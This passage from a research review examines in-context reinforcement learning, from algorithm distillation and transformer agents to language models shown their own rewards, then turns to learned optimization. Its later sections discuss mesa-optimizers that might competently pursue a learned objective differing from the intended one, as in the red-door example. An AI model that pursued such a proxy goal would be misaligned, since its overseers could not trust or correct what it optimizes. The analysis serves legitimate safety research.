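AD's rise from 0.28 to 0.4 can't come from Marks's rule, since no position is worth remembering. The rise is fair evidence that AD can learn something richer than a location. It doesn't meet Marks's test, though, because a single generator produced both the training and the test tasks. As Nikulin and colleagues note, all the tasks share the same observations, actions and underlying structure, in which the goal and the rules form a tree. A model could do well by working out which combination of familiar parts it is facing.

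### Single models for many domains

A model trained on several quite different environments might be more likely to learn a general learning algorithm. Polubarov and colleagues took this approach with AD in Vintix. But according to *Decision Pre-Trained Transformer is a Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learner*, AD's ability to generalize to unseen tasks remained limited after researchers had scaled it to multiple domains. That paper proposes DPT as the better alternative, which gives its researchers a reason to stress AD's limits. It extends DPT to several domains with flow matching, which trains a network to turn random noise into an output, here an action.

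Schmied and colleagues tested in-context methods on video games with randomly generated levels, where a new level changes the layout as well as the goal. None of the methods improved with practice.

### Transfer to different robots

The experiment closest to Marks's test is in *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents* (Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues, 2023). They recorded PPO as it learned a control task, kept only some of its successive policies (every third one, for example), and trained a transformer to predict the actions. This is AD on only part of the learning history, except that they also made many artificial tasks from the same recordings. For each task, they multiplied every observation by one random matrix and every action by another, using a new pair of matrices each time.

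Suppose the observation consists of a cart's position and a pole's angle, and at some moment these are 0.2 and −0.1. Two random matrices might turn this one situation into

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\-1&0.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.2\\-0.1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\-0.25\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}0.5&-1\\2&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.2\\-0.1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.2\\0.3\end{pmatrix}$$

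The network can't learn that the second number is the pole's angle, because the meaning of each number changes from task to task. It has to work out from the context what the numbers mean and what its actions do. Matrices of the right shape can also map the observations and actions of robots with different numbers of sensors and motors to a common size, so a fixed output layer is no longer an obstacle.

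Earlier work on image classification by Kirsch and colleagues gives reason to expect that training on more tasks will help. In that work, a transformer reads labelled examples and then has to label a new one. They describe three stages as the number of training tasks grows from one to about 17 million. With few tasks, the network memorizes them and learns nothing from its context. With more, it uses the context to identify which familiar task it is facing, but this doesn't help on a new dataset. With enough tasks, it can learn from examples of a kind it has never seen, such as pictures of clothing after training on handwritten digits. *Meta-Learning General-Purpose Learning Algorithms with Transformers* reports similar transitions, which also depend on model size and training settings.

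AD in Dark Room could well be in the middle stage, where a model identifies a familiar task from its context. Such a model improves with practice, as AD does, and Marks's rule is an example of this kind of identification. AD failed with 18 or fewer Key-to-Door tasks and succeeded with more than 1,200, which suggests that it got past memorization. Testing it on held-out goals from the same room can't show whether it got any further, because a model in the middle stage would also find those goals.

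The tests on unfamiliar robots are meant to show this. According to Kirsch and colleagues, their agents learned in context on control problems outside the training distribution, such as moving a jointed arm to a target (Reacher), balancing a pole on a cart (Cartpole) and making a simulated two-legged animal run (HalfCheetah). Cartpole has no rewarded location to return to, and HalfCheetah is not a scrambled version of Cartpole. If the agents became competent at these tasks, neither Marks's rule nor recognizing a familiar task would explain it.

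*Structured State Space Models for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used the same projections on networks trained with reward. It gave the networks 16 attempts at each randomly projected version of a cart-pole task that hides the velocities. The networks improved from one attempt to the next, and one architecture kept improving for longer than its training runs had lasted. The study then tested its method on five held-out control tasks without further training the weights. Because these networks were trained with reward, as in RL², their results don't show what a prediction objective can teach.

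The experiment by Kirsch and colleagues is designed to satisfy Marks's condition, and it is the only one of these tests on a prediction-trained model that does. The evidence that it succeeded is much weaker. The team presented the transfer to unseen environments as "Early results!", alongside longer contexts and training dynamics, and called the agents a first step. If the agents improved only from very poor to slightly less poor control, that would count as in-context learning on a new task but would not show a useful general algorithm. A convincing version would therefore have to report how close the agents came to an ordinary learner on each new robot. It would also need a comparison model trained on the same projected data with the rewards removed from the context, since a network could improve at balancing just by finding out which action moves which sensor.

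## Language models shown their own attempts and rewards

The models discussed so far learned from logs that researchers assembled to show either an agent learning or the best action. Large language models learn mainly from ordinary text, and nobody assembled learning histories for them. If they also improve by reading their own attempts and rewards, in-context reinforcement learning can arise without such logs.

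Experiments of this kind follow AD's test-time procedure. A program gives a frozen language model a task, its earlier answers and the reward for each. The model answers again, and the program scores the new answer and adds the answer and its reward to the context. The main difference from AD is that an action can be a whole answer, such as a computer program or a story.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "(apparent) reinforcement learning" for what happens when language models are shown their own attempts and rewards. The word "apparent" matters because the context gains attempts and rewards at the same time, so a model might do better only because it has more examples of what an answer looks like, even if it ignores the rewards. To test this, researchers have to change the rewards while keeping the attempts the same.

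### Exploration in bandits

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on bandit problems. In the main problem, the model chose among five buttons, one of which gave a reward with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4. The simplest prompt listed every past press and its reward, and the model had to reply with only the next button.

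In over 60% of 500-round runs with this prompt, GPT-4 stopped pressing the best button early on and never returned to it. In 50% of 100-round runs, it never pressed the best button in the second half. The same happened to an algorithm that tries each button once and then always presses the one with the best average so far in 48% of runs, to UCB in 2% and to Thompson sampling in 1%. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worse than GPT-4.

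Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried 32 prompt designs, and only one, used with GPT-4, led to good exploration. That prompt included a hint to explore and an instruction to reason step by step, and it replaced the list of presses with each button's number of presses and average payoff. With this prompt, GPT-4 never pressed the best button in the second half of the 200 rounds in 3% of runs, compared with 12% when it had the same hint and reasoning but the raw list. With some other prompts, GPT-4 had to give a probability for each button, and it kept pressing all the buttons about equally often.

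The summary contains everything in the history that helps identify the best button, so an outside program did part of the learning. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that such a summary may be hard to design for more complex tasks.

These models date from 2023 and are much weaker than current ones, but later work has found similar problems. *When Do We Need LLMs?* (2026) cites 2025 experiments by Schmied and colleagues in which language models explored poorly, favouring frequent actions and those that looked best so far. The models also failed to act on knowledge they already had. According to *Semantic Bandits* (2026), associations with the words in a prompt bias how models explore.

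### Learning from correct and incorrect answers

Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, used a task in which the model sees a different question each time. In Banking77, the model has to name the intent behind a customer's message to a bank, such as "get physical card". The prompt doesn't list the 77 possible intents. After each answer, the program tells the model in words whether it was right, but never gives the correct intent.

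The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, rose from 6.2% to 72.2% over 10,000 questions. It reached 86.2% when given as many correctly labelled examples as fit in its context.

This worked only when the program selected what went into the context. With the full record of right and wrong answers, Qwen2.5-7B reached only 17.4%. The successful version discarded all wrong answers and, for each new question, included each correct one with 10% probability. The random selection changed the context between questions, which led the model to try more varied answers.

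Monea and colleagues then changed the content of the feedback given to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The table shows the model's final accuracy with randomly selected contexts on Banking77 and on CLINC150, a similar task with 150 intents. Its starting accuracy was 17.2% on Banking77 and 24.6% on CLINC150.

| Past answers in the context | Banking77 | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 66.0% | 81.4% |
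| Correct and wrong answers, with true feedback | 45.8% | 58.2% |
| Correct and wrong answers, without feedback | 30.8% | 38.8% |
| Correct and wrong answers, with reversed feedback | 28.2% | 44.8% |
| Wrong answers only | 21.4% | 20.8% |

True feedback clearly helped, but the model still achieved 48% of its Banking77 gain and 42% of its CLINC150 gain when the program removed the feedback from the same kind of record. Monea and colleagues call the gains without feedback negligible, which is true when the context holds the full history but not in these experiments. Reading its own past answers seems to have helped the model even when it couldn't tell which were right.

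Accuracy on Banking77 fell from 66.0% to 45.8% when the program added wrong answers. A correct answer shows which of the 77 intents fits a question, whereas a wrong one rules out only one, so a good learner would gain little from wrong answers but wouldn't get worse.

The clearest evidence that reward matters comes from a version of the task that gave each intent a meaningless name, such as "label" followed by a random number, so only feedback could show which label belonged to which kind of question. When Llama was shown only its correct answers, its accuracy on Banking77 rose from 2.0% to 45.4%. Without feedback, it didn't improve.

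In this experiment, the program used the rewards to discard the failures. The model then learned from correct examples, as language models do with examples supplied by a person. Monea and colleagues explain their results in much the same way, as exploration combined with filtering and ordinary in-context learning. They leave open how to get a model to learn from its failures.

### Retrying the same task

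In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that reinforcement learning emerges in language models while they answer. They keep all earlier attempts, including failures, in the context and ask the model to try the same task again. In one version, the program alternates between asking for an answer unlike all previous ones and asking for one that earns a higher reward. In another, the model chooses which kind of answer to give.

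One task was the Game of 24, in which the model must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Song and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 both to play and to score each step from 0 to 3 based on how likely it still was to reach 24. The table shows the share of 100 problems solved. Two of the methods make a single attempt, and for the others a problem counts as solved if any of 50 attempts was correct.

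| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 6% |
| One long attempt with self-correction | 47% |
| Independent attempts | 49% |
| Self-Refine: the model criticizes and revises its answer | 47% |
| Reflexion: the model writes a lesson after each attempt | 44% |
| Attempts with rewards, alternating instructions | 90% |
| Attempts with rewards, model chooses | 84% |

If every attempt had an independent 6% chance of solving any given problem, 50 attempts would solve about 95% of the problems. Independent attempts solved only 49%, so the model must have found some problems much harder than others or kept making the same mistakes. A model that can see its earlier attempts can avoid repeating them, even without rewards. Song and colleagues therefore tested a version that showed no rewards and only asked for a different answer each time. It did significantly worse than the full method.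 Performance also dropped when they set all rewards to zero or kept only the last three attempts.

The same model produces the rewards in this task, so they contain no outside information. They may still help, since checking a step can be easier than finding it, but this is closer to searching with the model's own scores than to learning from an environment.

ScienceWorld, a text-based game in which an agent carries out school science experiments, is a better test of learning from an environment because the game itself gives the rewards. With GPT-4.1 mini, the average best return was 88 out of 100 for Song and colleagues' method, 83 for Self-Refine and 75 for independent attempts.

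The advantage in mathematics was less clear. Qwen3-32B solved 22.5% of problems from AIME, an American high-school competition, without help, 43.3% with Self-Refine and 46.7% with the new method. The scores move in steps of about 3.3 points, which suggests that the set had 30 problems and the new method solved one more than Self-Refine. With the model's reasoning mode on, Self-Refine did better, at 83.3% against 80.0%. Song and colleagues' claim that their method consistently outperforms the alternatives is therefore too strong.

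In another experiment, the model had to write the abstracts of papers published after its training data ended, and the reward measured how much of each real abstract's wording it recovered. Independent attempts and Reflexion soon stopped improving, while the new method improved over 200 attempts. Since the model could not have known the abstracts beforehand, this is the group's best evidence that the reward itself supplied information.

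They also found that 29% of 2,048 attention heads in Qwen3-32B attended significantly more or less to past answers with high rewards, compared with the 5% expected by chance. This suggests that the model distinguishes good answers from bad ones, but this correlation doesn't show that it uses the difference to choose its next answer.

### Test-time rethinking

The methods above need a score for each answer. *TR-ICRL* (Jiang, Zuo and colleagues, April 2026) proposed test-time rethinking, which replaces the score with a majority vote. For each test question, the program retrieves similar questions from the test set, without their answers. The model answers each one eight times, and the program treats the most common answer as correct. The program then tells the model which of its answers were "correct", and the model writes feedback on its reasoning. With this record in its context, the model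 answers the original question, again by majority vote.

With practice, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 7.9% to 18.8% on AIME 2024 problems and from 34.8% to 55.3% on AMC, an easier competition. But accuracy often fell in the later rounds, and Qwen3-8B did worse on AMC after six or ten rounds than with no practice. Jiang and colleagues think the growing context distracts the model.

A majority vote is a weak substitute for a true reward when the model is usually wrong. On AIME, many of the answers marked correct in the context were probably wrong, yet accuracy more than doubled. The gain may therefore have come more from worked examples and written feedback than from accurate rewards. The method did worse when the retrieved questions were less similar to the test question or came from another field. This shows that the choice of examples matters, but it doesn't separate the effect of the examples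 from that of the rewards.

### Changing the rewards and the attempts

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (October 2026) tested the two effects separately in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* They used ScienceWorld and two sets of programming tasks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, in which the reward is the share of tests a program passes. They kept the attempts in the context and changed only the rewards, which were true, flipped so that the worst attempts looked best, random, or missing.

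Qwen-3.5-9B did clearly better in all four versions than without context. It did about as well with random or missing rewards as with true ones, and slightly worse with flipped rewards on the programming tasks. The final scores for true and random rewards differed by 0.005 on HumanEval+ and 0.028 on MBPP+, on a scale from 0 to 1. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the 95% interval for the MBPP+ difference ran from −0.042 to 0.098, so a moderate benefit from true rewards remains possible.

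The next experiment gave six models the same five attempts for each task and again changed only the rewards. In 213 of 360 task-model pairs, true rewards did no better than no context. In 133, they helped, but random or flipped rewards did at least as well. True rewards did better than both in only 14. This count probably understates the effect of rewards because ties count against them, and ties are likely when a model passes every test under all conditions. If the three kinds of reward differed only by chance and never tied, true rewards would come first in at least a third (49) of the 147 cases where they helped.

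The most direct test measured how often Qwen-3.5-9B copied from ten attempts at a task placed in its context. The model wrote 500 new programs for each condition. Without the attempts in the context, 16.3% of the programs matched one of the ten by coincidence. With the attempts but not their rewards, 34.3% matched one. The table shows how often the model reproduced the attempts with the lowest and highest rewards.

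| Context | Copies of the worst attempt | Copies of the best attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Ten attempts, no rewards | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Ten attempts, true rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Ten attempts, this attempt's reward flipped | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Ten attempts, all rewards zero | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| Ten attempts, true rewards, this attempt placed last | 3.2% | 13.2% |

Rewards changed the copying in the direction expected from reinforcement learning, but the model was still more likely to write the worst program after seeing it fail than if it had never seen it. Asking the model not to repeat earlier attempts barely helped, and about 30% of its programs still matched one of them. An attempt's position in the context affected copying much more than its reward did.

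Kwon, Koh and colleagues also measured how much an attempt's presence in the context raises its probability. For an attempt $\tau$ in a set $\mathcal{M}$ of attempts at task $q$, the effect is

$$\Delta(\tau)=\log\pi_\theta(\tau\mid q,\mathcal{M})-\log\pi_\theta(\tau\mid q,\mathcal{M}\setminus\{\tau\})$$

averaged per token. Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model's probability for the attempt, and $\mathcal{M}\setminus\{\tau\}$ is the same set without it. The worst attempt had a value of 0.416 without rewards, so its tokens became about 1.5 times as likely on average. Adding a reward changed the value by at most 0.058, or 14% of the effect of showing the attempt.

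The 14% figure depends on which conditions are compared. The value was 0.360 when the worst attempt had its true low reward and 0.474 when it was labelled the best, a difference of 0.114, or 27% of 0.416. For the best attempt, presence alone raised the copying rate from 1.1% to 1.8%, and the true reward had a larger effect, raising it to 3.0%. These rates are small, and the paper's appendix gives somewhat different figures for the flipped rewards (3.6% for the worst attempt and 2.4% for the best). The data therefore support a weak effect of reward but do not give a precise estimate of its size.

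A final experiment changed the attempts themselves. On MBPP+, the average score was 0.245 with intact attempts in context, 0.243 with programs whose lines were shuffled, 0.242 with programs containing an inserted error, and 0.122 with attempts at a different task. A shuffled program no longer works, but it still contains most of the right lines, which may be enough to help. On ScienceWorld, attempts at a different task did about as well as intact attempts at the same one (−43.0 against −42.2), so the evidence that attempts must come from the same task is weaker there.

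From these results, they conclude that the method is closer to ordinary in-context learning from examples than to reinforcement learning.

### Why the results differ

The form of the feedback may explain part of the disagreement. Monea and colleagues told the model in words whether it was right, while Kwon, Koh and colleagues mostly used numbers. When they replaced the numbers with words such as "failure" and "success" on ScienceWorld, flipping the words reduced performance, although flipping the numbers had not.

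The tasks also differ in how much the model needs the reward. It can't find the answer without feedback when the labels are meaningless or it has never seen the abstract, but it already has a good idea of what a solution to a short programming task looks like. Kwon, Koh and colleagues suggest that the method succeeds mainly where a capable model can already produce good answers, and that rewards rarely override the model's existing preferences. They tested only fairly small models, none with over 100 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the strongest current models.

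### Low rewards in AD and in language models

AD can change its behaviour in response to low rewards, at least in the bandit test with reversed arms, where it had to abandon arms that gave little reward. The language models in the copying experiment behaved more like expert distillation, tending to continue what they had seen even when the rewards were low.

The difference may come from training. AD's training logs contain many failures followed by changes in behaviour, so a model has to make some use of low rewards to predict them. Ordinary text may contain fewer such examples. None of the language model experiments tested this explanation, and AD's results in Dark Room also fit the simpler rule of returning to rewarded cells.

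Turning failures into written lessons may reduce the copying. When Kwon, Koh and colleagues gave Qwen-3.5-9B only a written summary of its earlier attempts, about 12% of its programs matched one of them, compared with 16.3% without any context. On ScienceWorld, this method did about as well as showing the attempts with true rewards. Krishnamurthy and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4 explored better in bandit problems with a summary than with the raw history.

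### Training language models to explore

Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that language models may need training to explore well in complex tasks, and cite the decision-pretrained transformer, which learns by prediction, as an example. According to Monea and colleagues, Nie and colleagues (2024) took a related approach to contextual bandits, prompting or fine-tuning a language model to use the statistics that UCB uses, which an outside program kept.

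Fine-tuning on UCB's choices would amount to algorithm distillation with a pretrained model. It requires an algorithm that already explores well, which exists for bandits but not for open-ended tasks such as writing software. Training on the total reward over many attempts, as in RL², needs only a score for each attempt, but it would take a lot of computation with large language models because the model has to generate long sequences of attempts on many tasks. Just testing GPT-3.5 on bandits with 48 combinations of prompt and sampling settings took Krishnamurthy and colleagues about 200,000 queries.

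## What the results show about learned optimization

Three years before algorithm distillation (AD), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* when training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, including when nobody wants one. They named RL² and *Learning to reinforcement learn* as the existing research closest to producing such networks. Both trained networks on reward, whereas AD and the decision-pretrained transformer (DPT) train only on prediction. If the AD and DPT networks are optimizers, an optimizer can arise from an objective that does not include reward.

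### Base objective and mesa-objective

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, policies or plans for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights for those with a low loss. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, since the person who designed it did the searching. Observing what a system achieves is therefore not enough to tell whether it is an optimizer, because that depends on its internal structure.

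If gradient descent produces a network that is itself an optimizer, gradient descent is called the base optimizer and the network is called a mesa-optimizer. The base objective is the criterion training uses to select the network, and the mesa-objective is the criterion the network uses to select its outputs. Programmers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective comes from training, which settles on one that works well enough on the training tasks.

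The objective a model learns can differ from the one it was trained on without anyone noticing. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks red things would do equally well in training. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, it would skilfully navigate to the red objects instead of the doors.

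"Risks from Learned Optimization" also defines a behavioural objective, which is whatever a system's behaviour appears to optimize. Every system has one, even a bottle cap, whose behavioural objective is to act like a bottle cap.

In Algorithm Distillation (AD), the base objective is the probability that the network gives to the source algorithm's actions. The behavioural objective appears to be return, because return rises over successive episodes. It is unknown whether AD has a mesa-objective at all. If it has one, it could be the reward recorded in the context, or something that coincided with reward in training, such as standing on a cell that gave reward before. In Dark Room, the goal never moves, so these two always coincide and the network's behaviour can't show which one it pursues.

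### Improving, learning and searching

Saying that a network has learned to do reinforcement learning can mean three things. The weakest is that its behaviour improves with feedback. Experiments support this well for RL², AD and DPT, at least on tasks similar to those in training. The bandit tests by Wang and colleagues and by Laskin and colleagues also showed that the networks used the rewards in their input. The evidence is weaker for language models, which often improve just as much when the rewards in their context are random.

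A stronger claim is that the network runs a learning algorithm. By Laskin and colleagues' definition, any policy that reads a long enough history is an algorithm, so the claim has little content unless it specifies which algorithm. Researchers have identified algorithms inside a few small networks, such as the temporal-difference (TD) learning that emerged in linear attention layers. However, those layers were trained to predict values, and nobody has identified the algorithm in an ordinary AD model. Marks proposed a simple rule that would also explain the Dark Room results, which is to return to the cell that most recently gave a reward.

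No published experiment on AD or DPT shows that the network searches for outputs that serve an objective it represents, which is the strongest claim about learned optimization. A network can also learn without searching. In the two-machine game, a perfect DPT needs only to count the results that favour each machine and apply a softmax.

The closest evidence for search comes from von Oswald and colleagues, whose transformers were trained on next-item prediction and appeared to fit a small internal model by gradient descent. Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimizers because they search through possible parameters, so a network that does this would qualify. But its objective is to fit the internal model to the sequence so far. It doesn't choose actions or have an objective about what happens in the world. The TD networks are a less clear case because TD has no fixed loss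 to reduce.

The definition is also hard to apply to simple cases. UCB scores each machine and pulls the one with the highest score, which is arguably a search over five options. But an image classifier also scores every label and outputs the one with the highest score, and Hubinger and colleagues say that such classifiers generally don't perform optimization. One way to separate the two is by what the score represents. UCB's score is an optimistic estimate of what the machine will pay, so it concerns the consequences of the choice. To show that an AD model works like this, researchers would have to find such estimates inside it and show that they determine its actions.

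### The argument from a loss without reward

Training a network only to predict actions can arguably produce an optimizer. The AD loss does not include return, but to predict a learner's actions well, the network must compute roughly how those actions depend on past rewards. At test time, the network applies the same computation to its own history, and its return rises.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues had given a reason in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* to expect something similar from systems that predict people. People often act as optimizers, so a system that reasons about people probably has to reason about optimization, and it could reuse the same machinery to optimize. AD predicts the behavior of reinforcement learning agents instead of people.

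They also give a simple model of when training would favour a network that does some of the optimization itself. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Suppose the base optimizer can apply $P$ bits in total, and there are $N$ tasks that each need a completely different policy. A network that can apply $p$ bits by itself on each new task costs the base optimizer $f(p)$ bits to build. The rest of the budget goes into tuning the network for particular tasks, so each task receives

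$$\frac{P-f(p)}{N}+p$$

bits. For example, let the budget be 1,000 bits, and let a network that contributes 10 bits per task cost 500. With 10 tasks, tuning alone gives each task 100 bits, while the network that optimizes gives it only 50 + 10 = 60. With 1,000 tasks, tuning gives 1 bit and the network that optimizes gives 10.5. The two are equal at 50 tasks.

This fits AD's failure to improve on new tasks after training on only a few. But a network can get the bits it needs without search. In Dark Room, identifying which of the 81 cells holds the goal takes about 6.3 bits, and a network can get them by remembering where it received a reward. The model explains why training on many tasks favours networks that use their context, but not how those networks use it.

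### The reply that optimization came from the data

The main reply is that the training data already contained the optimization. Laskin and colleagues ran thousands of reinforcement learning agents, and the transformer compressed their behavior. DPT's labels came from policies that had already solved the tasks. On this view, the results show that a model trained to predict agents can act like one, but not that models trained to predict other things will.

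The table shows where reward influenced the training data in each method, and whether the trained model then improved with practice.

| Method | What the network predicts | How reward shaped the data | Did return improve in context? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD | A learner's next action | The learner adjusted its policy to earn more | Yes |
| Noise schedule | The next action of a fixed policy with fading noise | The policy already knew the goal, or PPO had trained it | Yes |
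| DPT | The optimal action | A rule or a trained agent had solved each task | Yes |
| State-Action Distillation | The best of several actions | A program tried every action and kept the most rewarding | Yes |
| Expert distillation | An expert's next action | The expert had solved the task | Hardly |
| Next-item prediction | The next observation | Not at all, since there were no actions or rewards | Not applicable |

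Every method that improved had access to competent behaviour. Without it, the AD loss does not train the network to improve, because rewards influence the network's actions only if they help to predict the recorded ones. For example, if all the logs record uniformly random play with five actions, the best prediction is a probability of one fifth for each action, whatever rewards the context contains.

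Expert distillation shows that competence in the data isn't enough either, probably because its logs contain no searching.

Von Oswald and colleagues trained networks on sequences from physical-style systems with no agents, yet the networks seem to run an optimization process. So a predictor can acquire a learning algorithm without copying a learner, but it hasn't been shown to acquire behaviour that raises reward in this way.

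### What the noise schedule adds

The noise-schedule experiments of Zisman and colleagues, in which the demonstrator never learned from reward, create difficulties for both sides.

The results weaken the argument that a rising return shows the network has learned an internal optimizer. Reward can help predict an action because the recorded agent reacted to it, as in AD's logs, or because the goal's location determined both the reward and the agent's moves, as in the noise-schedule logs. Training on either kind of data produces similar return curves, so the curves don't show which computation the network learned.

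The experiments also rule out the narrow version of the reply, that the network improves because it copies a learner. They do not rule out a broader version, because the network learned from a demonstrator that knew the way to the goal.

In Dark Room, the transformer earned more than twice as much reward as the best policy in its training data. An exact predictor that sampled its moves would have repeated the demonstrator's random errors, so the transformer probably did better by favoring the most common move. This doesn't require the network to seek reward, but it shows that a model can outperform every policy in its data.

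The reply is therefore right that models have so far acquired reward-seeking behaviour by copying agents in their training data. This is less reassuring for language models than for weather models, because weather data contain no agents to copy, whereas people who pursue aims and learn from mistakes wrote most of the text that language models train on. The origin of the optimization helps forecast which models will have it, but makes no difference to how those models behave.

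### The 2020 debate over emergent learning

AI safety researchers had already argued over similar evidence in 2020, in response to an account by Matthew Botvinick, a DeepMind neuroscientist and co-author of *Learning to reinforcement learn*. He held that a second learning algorithm emerges in a network that has short-term memory and is trained by reinforcement learning on related tasks. His group proposed that the brain works this way, with the dopamine system slowly training the prefrontal cortex, whose activity then carries out a faster kind of learning.

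Some readers of a forum post about this account took it as evidence that mesa-optimization is likely and hard to prevent. One machine learning researcher objected that the result follows from basic reinforcement learning theory. A gambler can't see which machine is best, so any good policy for a bandit has to depend on past rewards, just as a network that plays Pong has to look at the ball. If training finds a good policy, that policy will adapt whether or not the network searches internally, so the adaptation is not evidence of internal search.

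The researcher added that the evidence is just as unnecessary under the other common meaning of mesa-optimization, which covers any policy that learns without changes to its weights. By that definition, every generally capable system trained by reinforcement learning will be a mesa-optimizer, because a capable system has to learn quickly.

Defenders of the stronger reading pointed to behaviour that seemed hard to produce without search, such as the RL² agent finding its way through mazes. They also cited experiments that Wang and colleagues designed to distinguish planning with a model of the environment from repeating rewarded actions. Others answered that a trivial rule could handle the bandit tasks by usually choosing the action with the best reward over the last ten steps and otherwise choosing at random. One participant replied with evidence that such networks track the quantities an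 ideal Bayesian learner would need, as in the coin-toss experiment by Ortega and colleagues. This is a good answer to the trivial rule, but it isn't evidence of search, since the task only involves counting heads and tails.

The debate also produced an explanation of why learning would move into the network's activity. Gradient descent can use a reward only after the agent has acted. If a good action depends on something the agent discovered moments ago, the network has to process that information itself. A language model, for example, might have to work out what the prompt's writer is trying to do.

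The objection also applies to AD, with one change. A network that earns reward in a bandit has to use the past because the best policy does, while an AD network has to use it because the source algorithm did. In both cases, good training should produce dependence on history. The experiments with AD also show that the network can still use its history when the actions in it are its own instead of another agent's, and when the goal is absent from the training data. A low prediction loss doesn't imply either result, but these results don't show what the network computes.

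One participant suggested replacing the yes-or-no question with a spectrum. At one end, a model only locates the current task among those its training covered, and its behaviour stays close to the training data. At the other end, it learns something new in context, and the training data constrain it much less. AD in Dark Room appears to be near the first end. In their robot experiments, Kirsch and colleagues tried to move a model towards the second.

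### Mesa-search and mesa-control

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, had already questioned the focus on search. In *Selection vs Control*, he notes that the 2019 definition covers only selection, in which a system compares candidates, and excludes control. A thermostat, for example, controls a room's temperature without comparing alternatives.

In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski applies this distinction to learned systems. A mesa-searcher runs an internal optimization algorithm, such as a planner, to achieve an objective. A mesa-controller is any system whose strategies effectively steer towards an objective, whether it searches or has memorized what works. He argues that the two are equally concerning if they are equally effective, because the consequences are the same.

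He also thinks that no sharp line separates them. Between brute-force search and a lookup table, he places faster searches guided by heuristics, iterative methods such as Newton's, direct calculation and decision trees. The algorithms an in-context learner might compute are spread along this range. Marks's rule resembles a small decision tree, the count-and-softmax solution is a direct calculation, and a network that runs TD through its layers is iterative. Only a network that compared imagined paths would be near the brute-force end. In the planning version of AD by Son and colleagues, a program outside the network compares such paths.

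Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected that mesa-control covers any highly competent policy, which would make the term unnecessary. Demski partly agreed and proposed excluding systems that are totally myopic, meaning roughly that they don't steer towards anything beyond the current output. He was unsure how to define this exactly.

AD shows why learned optimization is difficult to define. Its training is myopic, because the loss scores each prediction separately and gives no credit for making later predictions easier. But this training can produce behaviour that serves a longer-term aim. A model trained on UCB logs will pull an untested machine now and use the result later, because UCB does.

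Demski also considers a definition that requires the system to represent its objective separately from its knowledge of the world. A system without such a representation might make mistakes in unfamiliar situations, but there is little reason for those mistakes to all favor the same outcome. This distinction is useful for comparing the explanations of AD. If the goal moves, an agent following Marks's rule returns to the old cell, which is simply a mistake. A network that represented "stand on cells that have given reward" as its aim, and planned to achieve it, would skillfully pursue the wrong goal in many different environments.

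### Pursuing reward or imitating a learner

Several results suggest that AD imitates a reward-seeking agent rather than seeking reward itself. According to Son and colleagues, it reproduces the slow updating of its source algorithm, although a system that sought reward would have no reason to be slow. It also performs poorly when its source algorithm does. DPT shows a similar pattern, since a perfect DPT would never pull a machine that only gives information about the others, however much reward that information would lead to.

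These results don't settle whether the network seeks reward or only copies the source algorithm, because a network might seek reward but lack the ability to do better. Ordinary tests can't settle this either. The source algorithm also seeks reward, so a good copy and a true reward-seeker would behave alike wherever the source does well.

Testing whether the network imitates its source algorithm or seeks reward would require a source with a known, consistent flaw. Suppose the source tries two slot machines ten times each in random order, then stays with whichever it tried first if that machine paid at least five times. If the first machine paid six times and the second nine, the source would stay with the first. A researcher could train AD on logs from this source and then show it that record. A network that imitates would choose the first machine, while one that seeks reward would choose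 the second. It would be surprising if a model reliably chose the second, since doing so would raise its training loss. The noise-schedule experiments come closest to this test, but their demonstrators made mostly random errors.

A variant of the red-door example would test whether the network has learned to seek reward or only a proxy for it. After normal training in Dark Room, the researcher could change the goal to give reward only when the agent steps onto it. An agent that stays on the goal would earn 1 per episode. If the goal is five steps away, an agent that keeps stepping off and back on would earn 8, one on every odd step from 5 to 19. A network that has only learned to stand on previously rewarded cells would stay put, while one that has learned a general learning algorithm should eventually find the better routine. The result would be clearest if researchers first confirmed that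 the source algorithm finds it.

Neither experiment would show that the network represents an objective. To show that, researchers would have to find an internal estimate of how much reward each action will bring, change it during the forward pass, and check whether the choice follows the altered estimate in many contexts. Fang and Rajan's study shows that such analysis is feasible for a small DPT, although they looked for its learning strategy rather than an objective.

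A finding that the transformer merely imitates would be only partly reassuring, because in familiar situations imitating a reward-seeking agent has the same effects as seeking reward. The effects would differ in unfamiliar situations, where Hubinger and colleagues (2019) expect a mesa-optimizer to keep pursuing its own objective competently, while an imitator would have no such objective.

### Conditioning a predictor that can learn

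The possibility of in-context learning affects a proposal for using powerful models safely. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (*Conditioning Predictive Models*, 2023) suggest building models that only predict and then conditioning them, which means giving them a context that makes a useful continuation likely. The model treats the context as observations, infers what state of the world would have produced them, and predicts what would come next. The researchers would use it to predict the work of capable people, such as AI safety research by human experts.

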